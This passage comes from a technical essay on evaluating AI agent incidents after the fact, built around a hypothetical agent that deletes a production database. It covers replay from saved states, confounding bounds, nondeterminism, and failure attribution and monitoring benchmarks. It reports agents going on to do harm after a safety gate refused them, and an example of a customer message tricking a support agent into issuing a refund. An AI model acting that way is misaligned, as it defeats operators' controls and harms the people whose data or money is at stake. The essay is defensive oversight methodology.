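The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate, because the 25% limit falls inside both ranges. Based on the reruns, the lenient gate was rejected and the strict one approved, and the live runs led to the same decisions. With the log already available, the reruns used 15% of the agent calls needed to run both gates live on every task.

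Treating a refusal as a stop confuses blocking a command with preventing the harm, and here it would have led to exactly the wrong decisions. After a refusal, the agents often did harm anyway, and they often finished the task. Assuming that they stopped put the lenient gate's harm rate just under the limit, and it made the strict gate fail the success requirement by counting every retry as a failed task.

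These results come from a sandbox and from agents that were not trying to evade the monitor. The reruns are evidence only if a restored run behaves like a live one. Longer tasks make the log less useful for retry gates. In a 600-run log with a limit of 40 steps, the share of runs consistent with a retry gate fell from 77% after one step to 57% after forty, and the range for the gate's harm rate widened to 4.3–47.3%. A stopping gate's harm rate stayed near 4.3%, although missing outcomes in the log could have raised it to 6.7%.

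A log is even less useful to reviewers who blame the model. Zhao and colleagues gave a newer model the inputs and random seeds from 99 logged runs, and it reproduced none of them. The original model reproduced all 99, so the replay did not cause the mismatch. Reviewers will therefore usually need new runs from the beginning to test the claim that a different model would not have done the same thing.

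### Causes missing from the log

Suppose other teams at the company had already switched on the confirmation rule. Their logs contain requests and answers, so the reviewer could compare deletions in runs with and without the rule. But the teams probably had reasons for switching it on. In the hypothetical figures below, they switched it on mainly for work close to production data, where deletions are more common whether or not the rule is on.

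| Production databases deleted | Rule on | Rule off |
|---|---|---|
| Work close to production data | 160 of 800 runs (20%) | 60 of 200 runs (30%) |
| Routine work | 4 of 200 runs (2%) | 24 of 800 runs (3%) |
| All runs | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) |

The rule cuts deletions by a third in both kinds of work. If the company had applied it to all 2,000 runs, the agent would have deleted the database in 11% of them, compared with 16.5% if it had applied it to none. But if the logs don't record the kind of work, the reviewer sees only the bottom row, where the rule appears to double deletions. Collecting more runs of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

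*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) defines an unmeasured confounder as a variable absent from the data that influences both the action and the result. Bottou and colleagues found a likely example in logs from the Bing search engine. People clicked on the second advert on a page 7.5% of the time when the system expected the top advert to do well, and 6.2% of the time when it didn't. But when the researchers split the pages into two groups by how promising the second advert was, the pattern reversed in both groups. The most likely explanation is that some users were searching for something to buy and clicked more on every advert. Bottou and colleagues warn that another cause they had not thought of could reverse the conclusion again.

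Agent logs contain many candidates for such causes. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's report on a study by Anthropic, says that experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code let it act with less approval than new users do, and suggests that they also set it more ambitious tasks. If so, comparing runs with and without approval would partly mean comparing easy tasks with hard ones. Server load can have a similar effect. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) reports that heavy load can make calls to a language model fail, so that an agent falls back on substitute behaviour. The researchers analysed the heavily loaded games separately to avoid mistaking those failures for the effects of a strategy.

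Hidden causes do not bias the verdicts on runs that agree or stop, because replay compares each run with itself, and anything hidden in that run was the same under both policies until the first deviation. They can bias a verdict when a reviewer uses other runs to estimate what would have happened after that point.

The risk of hidden causes also depends on who made the decision. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard example of a doctor who chooses a treatment partly from intuition that isn't recorded in the patient's chart. A language model has no comparable private source of information about the case. If the log holds the model's entire context and the server settings, any remaining variation in its choice comes from random sampling. Hidden causes are a greater worry for decisions that people make about the agent, such as which approval rules to switch on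 and which requests to approve.

### Putting limits on hidden influence

Off-policy evaluation is the estimation of how well one policy would perform from data collected under another. A common method gives more weight to logged runs that resemble what the alternative policy would have done. The weight of a run is the product, over its steps, of

(probability of the logged action under the alternative policy) / (probability of that action under the actual policy)

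The weighted average of harm then equals the harm rate under the alternative policy if the log contains the actions that policy would take and no hidden cause influences both actions and outcomes. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) calls the second condition sequential ignorability and describes it as almost always false when analysts do not know the policy that produced the data.

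Without that condition the log does not identify the rate, but an analyst can still bound it by assuming a limit on the hidden cause's influence. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, expresses this limit as a number Γ of at least 1, the largest factor by which knowing the hidden cause may raise or lower the odds of an action relative to the overall odds in the log. A Γ of 1 means the hidden cause has no influence. In the table, half of all runs have the rule on, so the overall odds of the rule being on are 1. Those odds are 4 for work close to production data and 1/4 for routine work, so Γ is 4.

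The limit restricts how far the log can misrepresent an outcome. If a share π of runs took the action, the true rate of an outcome lies between the observed rate multiplied by

π + (1 − π)/Γ  and  Γ + π(1 − Γ)

with the extra requirement that the corrected rates of all outcomes add up to 100%. For π = 0.5 and Γ = 4, the multipliers are 0.625 and 2.5. The harm rate with the rule on is therefore between about 10% and 41%, and with the rule off between about 5% and 21%. The true figures of 11% and 16.5% lie inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap so much that the reviewer cannot say whether the rule helps.

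A reviewer would not know that Γ is 4, because the log does not record the hidden cause. The usual approach is to find how large Γ must be before the conclusion fails. Here it fails at a Γ of about 1.95, where the ranges begin to overlap. The reviewer can then ask people who know the teams whether something unrecorded could have nearly doubled the odds of switching on the rule. In this example it clearly could, so the reviewer should drop the conclusion that the rule causes deletions. Values of Γ from different papers are not always comparable. Namkoong and colleagues compare two values of the hidden cause with each other rather than with the average, which would make Γ 16 for the same table.

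The bounds widen quickly when a hidden cause affects many decisions in a run. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a case where the actions have no effect. A hidden coin flip decides whether a run ends well and slightly biases each of the agent's choices. With their Γ set to 2, the agent takes a certain action 59% of the time in runs that will end well and 41% of the time in the others. After one decision, 59% of the runs with that action end well. Among runs where the agent took it ten times in a row, 32 out of 33 end well, so the action wrongly appears to prevent almost all bad endings.

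They obtained much tighter bounds by assuming that the hidden cause affects only one known decision. Their comparison of two policies in a simulation of sepsis treatment then held for Γ up to 5.6. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that if the hidden cause may affect every decision, the bounds become uninformative for any realistic Γ once there are more than a handful of decisions.

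The bounds also depend on how long the hidden cause lasts. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, derived the tightest possible bounds for tasks with no fixed end. Bruns-Smith attributes their success to the assumption that the hidden cause takes a fresh value at every step, and finds that existing methods give extremely conservative bounds when it persists. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) likewise covers only hidden causes that act within a single stage. Task difficulty and the on-duty engineer's attentiveness usually last for the whole run, so agent logs often present the harder case of a persistent hidden cause.

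If a team switches the confirmation rule on or off once, before the run begins, the reviewer has only one decision to assess, and bounds like those for the table remain usable. If the reviewer wants to reconstruct the effect of dozens of individual approvals, the bounds will probably be too wide to help. In future, the company can avoid this problem by switching the rule on for a randomly chosen half of its runs. Neither the kind of work nor any other hidden cause can then influence which runs have the rule, so comparing deletion rates between the two halves gives the rule's average effect.

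## Rerunning the agent from a saved state

The log of the deletion contains no confirmation request, so reviewers must rerun the agent to find out what would have happened after one. They restore a saved state from before the step under review, change one thing and let the agent continue. They repeat this enough times to estimate how often harm follows, and compare the result with reruns in which they changed nothing. Zhao and colleagues used such reruns where their logs did not show how the agent would have continued.

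### The procedure and its control

The reviewers rerun the agent from the same state in two groups, called arms. One arm uses the alternative policy, and the other, the control, uses the actual policy. Reviewers need the control because the database survives in 70% of reruns even when the policy is unchanged.

A control also accounts for the side effects of restoring a machine, such as a closed connection or an emptied cache. If both arms start from the same restored copy, they share these side effects, so a difference between them still comes from the policy.

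The two arms estimate how often each outcome follows under each policy, given everything that had happened up to the saved state. Every chance event after that point happens afresh in each rerun. The reruns can settle a claim about rates, but only for the chosen starting point. The harm rate under the actual policy might be close to 100% if the reruns start just before the delete command, but 2% if they start at the beginning of the task. A harm rate therefore means little unless the review also gives the step at which the reruns began.

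The control arm is also a rough test of the restoration's accuracy. If 300 control reruns produced no deletion, either the original deletion was a rare accident or the restored copy lacked something that had contributed to it.

### Changing one thing

The confirmation rule is easy to change on its own because software outside the model enforces it. Claims about the prompt are harder to test because some providers restrict what customers can change partway through a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a customer edits the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back model reasoning that originally came after the edited part. That reasoning also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so an outside investigator would need the company's cooperation.

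Swapping the model can also shorten the history it continues from. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that when a conversation moves from Opus 5.5 to most other models, the service drops the recorded reasoning and the request still succeeds. Reviewers could make the comparison fair by removing the reasoning from the control arm as well, but then neither arm would start from quite the situation that existed before the agent made the deletion.

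Reviewers may also suspect that something in the agent's history, such as an early mistake that stayed in its context, caused the failure. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that this kind of claim needs an experiment in which the agent continues from the same state with an altered history. They name four ways to alter the history.

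| Manipulation | What the reviewers do | Example in the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Correct earlier errors in the record the agent reads | Replace a wrong server name with the right one |
| Provenance swap | Keep the text but attribute it to a different source | Present the agent's own note as the output of a tool |
| Placebo history | Substitute harmless text of the same length and number of turns | Replace the earlier steps with routine file listings |
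| Counterfactual injection | Insert an error, an outdated value or a summary | Add an outdated list of servers to a run that had none |

Such edits can have large effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues on maths and logic problems, in which models saw wrong claims presented either as their own reasoning or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Relabelling the source without changing the wording raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points.

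Editing only the transcript works badly if the mistake also changed the agent's environment. Suppose the agent had earlier copied the production password into the test configuration file. If the reviewers corrected only the transcript, it would contradict the file, which could never happen in a real run. The reviewers would have to restart from before the mistake or repair the file as well.

### What a saved state has to contain

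Rerunning an agent from a saved state often requires more than a copy of the code. *Returning to Development States* (2026) describes a half-finished repair task in which the agent's progress depended on a database outside the code repository. A Git diff, which records changes to code, did not include the database. Restoring the entire machine brought back the database and nearly halved the model computation the next agent needed.

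Running programs are also part of the state. *SWE-Residual* (2026) saved both the files and the live processes of a container, an isolated software environment. Before using a restored copy, it checked that an agent could connect to the copy and run commands, and that the task's scoring program still worked.

When the task depends on dates, the clock affects the rerun. The engineer asked the agent to clear "old records", and a rerun a month later would find more records that count as old.

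Services on other machines are harder to restore, because they can change while the agent's own files stay the same. *Planarian* (2026) presents a system that captures local and remote state together as one version. The system is meant to help agents recover from errors, so it keeps the agent's memory of failed attempts when it rolls back the environment. A reviewer has to rewind that memory too, or the rerun agent will start with a record of having deleted the database.

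Restoring a saved state can fail without any error message. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the program kept using a version it held in memory. They noticed only because they compared the restored contents with the saved ones. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, lets the model act only after the restored tool outputs, database values and file fingerprints pass such checks. The training system in *Occamy-1.0* (2026) likewise rejects any replay whose fingerprints do not match.

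If nobody saved a state, reviewers can try to rebuild one by repeating the recorded actions from the start. *AndroidFlux* (2026) attempted this for 80 errors by phone-operating agents and reached the same faulty state in 65. A main reason for the 15 failures was material left over from earlier tasks. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a more elaborate method for coding agents. It infers the initial environment from later evidence in the log, repeats the tool calls, and corrects the copy wherever a result differs from the recorded one. The corrected copy agrees with the log, but it may be wrong about anything the agent never looked at, such as a backup it would have checked under a different policy.

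### Identical snapshots that ran differently

A restored run can match a live one in two senses. Under exact replay, the restored run repeats the live run bit for bit when given the same chance events. Under equality of distributions, restored runs with new chance events end in each outcome as often as live runs would. Equality of distributions is enough for claims about how often an outcome occurs, but comparing individual runs under the same chance events requires exact replay.

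For either purpose, Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original run or a reference run. None of the earlier rerun methods they list, including Causal Agent Replay, reported one. Min and colleagues, for example, rebuilt 590 states by repeating recorded commands. They verified that the commands were the same but did not measure whether the resulting states were also the same.

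Pakhomov and Nijkamp then tested whether identical snapshots are enough for exact replay. They used 24 intermediate states from AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which tool calls can fail at random, and set the failure rate to 5% and then 20%. A fixed script made the tool calls, so no language model added randomness. They used a hash, a short code computed from the stored data, to confirm that the restored copies of each state were identical. They gave each state its own seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, and used the same seed for the live run and the restored copies.

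| States with a difference, out of 24 | 5% failure rate | 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies compared with each other | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy compared with the live run | 9 | 20 |
| Rebuilt by repeating the recorded commands, compared with the live run | 0 | 0 |
| Restored with the random stream's position, compared with the live run | 0 | 0 |
| Final grade, in any comparison | 0 | 0 |

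The benchmark draws each tool failure from a stream of random numbers fixed by the seed. The live run had used part of this stream by the time of the snapshot, but the snapshot did not record the position, so every restored copy began again at the start. The copies therefore agreed with one another even where they diverged from the live run. They diverged from it about as often as unrelated random streams would have, which the researchers estimated at 45% of states at the lower failure rate and 84% at the higher. Saving the stream's position with the snapshot removed every divergence.

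The final grade never differed because the script retried each failed call, up to ten times, until it succeeded. Anyone who checked only the outcomes would therefore have concluded that the replay was perfect. A real agent may not simply retry. If a call to the test database timed out, the coding agent might try the other password. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how often such differences change what a model does, so their experiment gives a reason to check restorations but no estimate of how many published reruns are wrong.

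The live run is over by the time of a review, so reviewers can check their restored copy against the log by repeating the recorded commands and comparing each result. To estimate a rate, they need to give each rerun its own seed rather than restore the random stream's position. If 300 reruns all started from the same position, they would meet much the same tool failures and provide less information than 300 independent runs would. Reviewers can also pair the runs by using the same set of seeds in both arms, but treating the pairs as answers about individual cases requires an assumption about noise.

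### Why hosted models do not repeat themselves

Even a perfect copy of the machine leaves out the language model if the model runs on a provider's servers. Models write text in fragments called tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output. Atil, Aykent and colleagues tested this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) by running five models ten times each on identical questions. Accuracy on some tasks varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. When they ran one of the models on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, it produced the same output every time.

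The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned the next word a 49.75% probability of being "know" and a 43.91% probability of being "have". In another run the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead, and the answers diverged from there. Across twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

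Customers see such changes even when they alter nothing themselves. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to the changing size of those batches, which affects the order of the additions. The lab sent a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

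A changed token can affect an agent more than a chatbot, because it may be part of a command, and the command determines what the agent sees next. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports tests on 80 multi-step tasks with one request at a time, which ruled out the effect of batches. Servers usually cache intermediate results for text they have already processed. With the cache off, every repeated run matched token for token. Reading from the cache instead of recomputing changed 37.4% of episodes for one model at 16-bit precision, and 82.5% when the researchers compressed the model to four bits. A restored agent often sends its history to a server that no longer has it cached, and this alone can make the rerun differ from the original.

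Engineers can remove these differences, but processing becomes slower. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, its fastest version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) suggested that such slowdowns were why operators mostly kept deterministic processing for debugging and verification. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has since brought the time per token to within 4% to 17% of normal, while the deterministic modes already built into two common serving systems took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as normal.

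Customers of a hosted model can seldom choose a mode that makes its outputs reproducible. OpenAI accepts a seed but promises only a best effort to reproduce outputs, and says it may change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. Microsoft warns that answers can vary even when the seed and the server configuration identifier both match. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice among tokens but does not affect rounding or batching. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model exact copies of earlier requests with the same seed, at temperature 1, and it reproduced none of the four outputs they could compare. A model on servers they controlled reproduced all 34. The hosted result rests on only four comparisons, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

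This nondeterminism is mostly a nuisance for a rate claim, because fresh reruns sample the effects of rounding along with other sources of chance. Reviewers should keep the deployed agent's temperature, since setting it to zero would change the policy. They should also alternate runs between the two arms so that server load and any update affect both equally. The problem is more serious for a run-specific claim, because reviewers usually cannot repeat the original run with a hosted model, even with nothing changed.

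### How many reruns are enough

The reviewers in the database case could afford many thousands of reruns. With a smaller budget, they can use the standard formula for comparing two proportions, which gives the number of reruns needed in each arm:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *m* is the average of the two harm rates, *p*₁ and *p*₀. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the chance of finding a difference when the policies are equally harmful. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 30% and 20%, *n* is about 293 per arm, or 586 reruns in total. For rates of 30% and 25%, *n* is about 1,250 per arm.

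Detecting a difference takes fewer reruns than measuring it precisely. With 293 reruns per arm, the 95% margin of error on a ten-point difference is about seven points. With 50 per arm it is about 17 points, so even if the observed rates matched the true rates exactly, reviewers could not rule out that the confirmation rule makes deletions more common.

Reruns from several saved states of the same task resemble one another, so the formula overstates how much information they provide. In planning an experiment with 288 states and three reruns of each, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimated that the 864 reruns in an arm would provide only as much information as 400 to 550 independent ones. The smallest difference they could reliably detect was eight to ten points, up from four or five in an earlier draft of the plan. Showing that two arms agree to within five points would take even more data, about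 1,500 independent pairs by their calculation. The same sample-size calculation applies to certifying that restored runs match live ones in distribution.

A run of harmless results is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the true harm rate were 5%, all 60 of 60 reruns would be harmless 4.6% of the time, so 60 harmless reruns are still consistent with a rate of about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate after *n* harmless reruns is 3/*n*, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 harmless reruns.

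Some reruns will crash before the agent has done anything, and reviewers should not count these as harmless. *SWE-Residual* accepts a failure only if the scoring program ran its tests and returned a result, and *SecondChance* separately reports jobs in which the server rejected the restored history. If crashes are more common in one arm than the other, excluding the crashed reruns can bias the comparison.

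### People, markets and retired models

The engineer on duty cannot answer thousands of confirmation requests as if each were the only one that night, so the reviewers need a stand-in. This can be a program that approves a set share of requests or a language model playing the engineer. Replaying recorded replies would not work, because the agent words its requests differently each time. For the same reason, *SecondChance* uses a simulated user to answer each new continuation.

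When a stand-in answers the agent's confirmation requests, the stand-in's habits affect the measured harm rate. The agent deletes the database in 30% of runs when nobody asks for confirmation. If all of those runs would produce a request, and a refusal always ended the danger, a harm rate of 20% would mean the stand-in approved two dangerous requests in three. An engineer who approved one in three would lower the rate to 10%, and one who approved everything would leave it at 30%. Reviewers cannot learn from more reruns how often the engineer on duty would have approved. Records of how the company's engineers answered similar requests would help. Without them, reviewers can report the harm rate for several approval rates, but this still assumes that a refusal ends the danger, and the agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiments often did harm after being refused.

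Markets raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose a trading agent lost money and the reviewers rerun it against recorded prices. They are assuming that its orders were too small to move those prices, and that no other trader would have reacted to different orders. This is reasonable if the agent traded a few shares of a large company, but not if its selling helped cause prices to fall. A simulated market would react, but only in the ways its designers had built in.

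Providers also retire models. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its service on 30 November. A company that did not begin reviewing an October incident involving that model until December could no longer expect to rerun the model on Anthropic's service. A successor would be a different policy, so it could not serve as the control. Companies that depend on hosted models therefore have a reason to run the control arm within weeks of an incident, even if they have not yet decided which alternatives to test.

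## Finding the step that decided the outcome

Reviewers have to choose which step to change before they rerun an agent. The confirmation rule makes this easy because it acts only at the delete command. But a team that wants to fix the agent also needs to know where the run went wrong. Suppose the log of the deletion has ten steps. At step 4 the agent writes down the production server's address as that of the test database, at step 9 it connects to that address, and at step 10 it deletes the data. Most engineers would start their repairs at step 4 rather than step 10.

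### Naming a step from the transcript

The usual method, called failure attribution, is to give the transcript to a person or a language model and ask for the earliest step whose error led to the failure. The 2025 benchmark Who&When made this a standard task by collecting failed runs of multi-agent systems in which annotators had marked the responsible step and agent. A model scores a point for naming the same step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) states that the original Who&When paper reported step accuracies of 25.5% on algorithm-generated runs and 8.8% on longer, hand-crafted ones.

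Newer models do better at finding the decisive step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported best scores of 52.4% on the algorithm-generated runs, by GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39.3% on the hand-crafted ones, by Claude Opus 4.8. The hand-crafted scores are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests only 28 test transcripts, so small differences between models mean little. Models are better at naming the responsible agent, which Claude Opus 5 did in 82% of the hand-crafted runs. According to *VERSE* (2026), a transcript is also a much better guide to the type of failure than to where it began.

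One problem is that several steps may deserve the label. In TRAIL, another benchmark, 81% of the transcripts contain more than one marked error, so labellers need a rule for picking one. *SearchAuditor* (2026) tells its labellers to mark the step that set the wrong path, "not the last chance to fix it". In the database case, that rule selects step 4, while choosing the last chance would select step 9 or 10.

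Later benchmarks create the errors themselves, so the location of each one is known. *AgenTracer* labelled runs by replaying them with changes and by injecting faults. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run exactly up to some step, then injects a failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known faulty steps. On 311 of these runs, all by an agent that plays text games, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) measured accuracies of 58.8% for GPT-4.1, 57.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 56.3% for o3.

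Xu and Gao also found that the injected errors could be recognised without understanding the run. A simple classifier that scored each step only on its own words picked the faulty step in all 311 runs by one agent and in 95% of 3,276 runs by another. In the text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the error, so naming the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when plausible reasoning was added after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most nine points, so they were not relying on where the reasoning stopped. A company that trains its own model to review incidents could easily end up with one that relies on this cue.

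### What a transcript leaves out

Perfect agreement with the annotators would not establish which step caused the deletion, because a transcript records only one course of events. If the agent had written down the right address at step 4, it might have connected to the test database and caused no harm. It might also have connected to production anyway, for example because it tried the production password first. Both possibilities are consistent with the same transcript, so a reader can only guess whether the wrong address caused the deletion, based on how such agents usually behave.

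High agreement can also come from the labelling convention. Naagarajan and Streif built a benchmark from agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. In three of its five parts, always choosing the last step matched the label in 67%, 88% and 96% of failures. In most of these failures the agent gave up, and under the convention the decisive step is the one where it gave up. The same rule does much worse on other benchmarks, matching the label in 12% of the hand-crafted runs of Who&When.

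The researchers then used replay to look for points of no return, steps after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. In a separate test on 38 failures with a confirmed point of no return, the best rule based on position alone picked the right step 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess. Both figures are high because many runs were only a few steps long.

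### Restarting from every step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked labels against reruns. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent and restarted the agent repeatedly from different steps of each, using about 330 reruns per failure. This gave an estimate of

*V*(*h*ₜ) = P(success | everything up to step *t*, and the remaining step budget)

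The loss at step *t* is *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ). In a failed run, the losses add up to the agent's chance of success at the start, so each step accounts for a share of the total.

Four language models then marked the first mistake in each run. The chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps they named, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where it fell most. The two newest models also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator marked mistakes in successful runs less often. Still, the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten steps tested from that annotator's labels.

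The largest drop in success rate usually came early, at a step that looked harmless. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the program. Reruns from just before that step succeeded 9 times in 32, and reruns from just after it succeeded 0 times in 32. Older models tended to mark the action that followed such a wrong turn as decisive, while newer models tended to mark the step where the agent stated its mistaken diagnosis.

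In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. Even when one did, it was hard to locate. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact step only 28% of the time. If a review template has a box for "the decisive step", reviewers may therefore have to name a step that doesn't exist, or one that hundreds of reruns cannot identify.

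Which step appears decisive also depends on whether reviewers measure the increase in risk as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the risk of deletion is 2% at the start of the task, 30% after the wrong address at step 4, and nearly 100% after the connection at step 9. Step 9 adds the most percentage points, but step 4 makes the deletion fifteen times as likely. Reviewers should report the full risk curve when they can, because it is more informative than either answer.

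### Scoring a diagnosis by its repair

A diagnosis can also be judged by whether acting on it would have helped. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, give a model a failed run and ask it to choose one step and one replacement action. They restore the environment to its state just before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent continue on its own five times. The model can't send the agent advice, since the replacement has to be an ordinary tool call. The score, which they call causal repair, is

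causal repair = (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ)

Here *a*′ is the replacement at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the agent's own action, *k* is the number of continuations, and *Y* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The second term is a placebo that repeats the original action using the same restoration procedure, like the control arm in a comparison of policies. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at random steps, without any diagnosis, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. After they subtracted the placebo, this baseline scored −0.6 points.

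The runs come from a simulation of an online shop's back office, where agents handle refunds, recalls and stock. Before each intervention, the software repeats the recorded actions and checks that every observation matches byte for byte. A full match serves as a replay certificate for the environment, but not for the language model.

Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is not reliable. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, and Haiku gained 15 points when the researchers raised it. There were five failures that no model repaired, possibly because some of them combined several independent mistakes.

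One example shows how much the details of a repair matter. An agent had failed to send a customer the correct email about compensation. Seven models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five under the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three in five under the placebo. These samples are small, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

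Canale and Soulis note that an effective repair need not correct the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a repair at either step can fix the outcome. In the database case, reviewers could correct the address at step 4 or block the command at step 10. Both repairs could score well, and the operator may prefer the second because it also stops deletions with other causes.

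The scores apply to persistent failures, because Canale and Soulis kept a failed run only if the agent succeeded in at most 20% of placebo continuations from its first irreversible action. The database deletion would probably not qualify, since the database survives in 70% of reruns from the saved state with nothing changed. A perfect repair could raise that rate by only 30 percentage points. When a failure is mostly bad luck, even a repair based on the best diagnosis has a small effect, and reviewers need far more than five continuations to measure it.

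### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Reviewers may want to claim that a second model watching the agent would have prevented the harm. *ReplayRCA* includes a more realistic test of this than showing that model the log and seeing whether it spots the mistake. A supervisor model follows the run as it unfolds and sees each irreversible action before it happens. It may replace one of these actions, but it does not know whether the run will fail. The test also includes 25 successful runs to catch supervisors that intervene too readily.

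Four models worked on the same 62 failures in two roles, diagnosing finished runs and supervising live ones. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 at diagnosis and +30.6 at supervision, a significant gap of 14.5 points. The other three models showed no significant difference between the roles. As a supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early, usually by making the agent read another document, and the agent could still make the same mistake later.

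One model out of four is weak evidence for a general gap, but it is enough to show that we can't assume a model that finds the error afterward would have caught it live. A model that is told the database was lost can search the log for the cause. A live monitor would have had to doubt the address at step 4, or the connection at step 9, while everything still looked normal. Testing whether it would have done so requires rerunning the task with the monitor in place.

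### Redrawing one decision

*ReplayRCA* relies on a model to suggest a better action, whereas *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lets the same agent decide again. It keeps everything before step *k* unchanged and reruns the agent from that step many times. The step's effect is the difference between the resulting harm rate and the harm that actually occurred. Users can also force a particular action, alter a tool's result, edit the context or swap the model.

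Restarting the agent at step *k* makes early steps seem important even when they are not, because the agent also makes new decisions at every later step. Suppose step 2 has nothing to do with the deletion. Restarting there still saves the database in many reruns, because the agent gets another chance to write the address correctly at step 4.

Shah's solution, the point-of-commitment rule, is to select the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After that step, having the agent decide again no longer prevents the failure. In Shah's example, a customer message tricks a support agent into giving a refund. Under the rule, reviewers select the step where the agent decided on the refund, not the later step where it issued it.

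Shah's rule selects the last chance to avoid the harm, which *SearchAuditor* tells its labellers to ignore. Both conventions are reasonable, but they can give different answers for the same run, so reviewers have to state which one they used. The result of Shah's rule also depends on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent, already connected to production, would reconsider the delete command once in 200 tries. Reviewers would almost certainly miss this effect with 50 reruns, and the rule would select an earlier step, but with many thousands they could detect it, and the rule would select the delete command. Reviewers could avoid this problem by deciding in advance how large an effect has to be to count.

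Shah tested the estimates only on small synthetic models with known answers. In one, three steps led to the outcome, and the method correctly identified the middle one as the step that decided it. This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but leaves open how well the method works on real agents with long histories and tools that have side effects.

### When one success is enough

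Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, use a more generous test. A language model proposes *K* small corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns failure into success:

responsibility of step *i* = 1 if at least one of *K* repairs succeeds, otherwise 0

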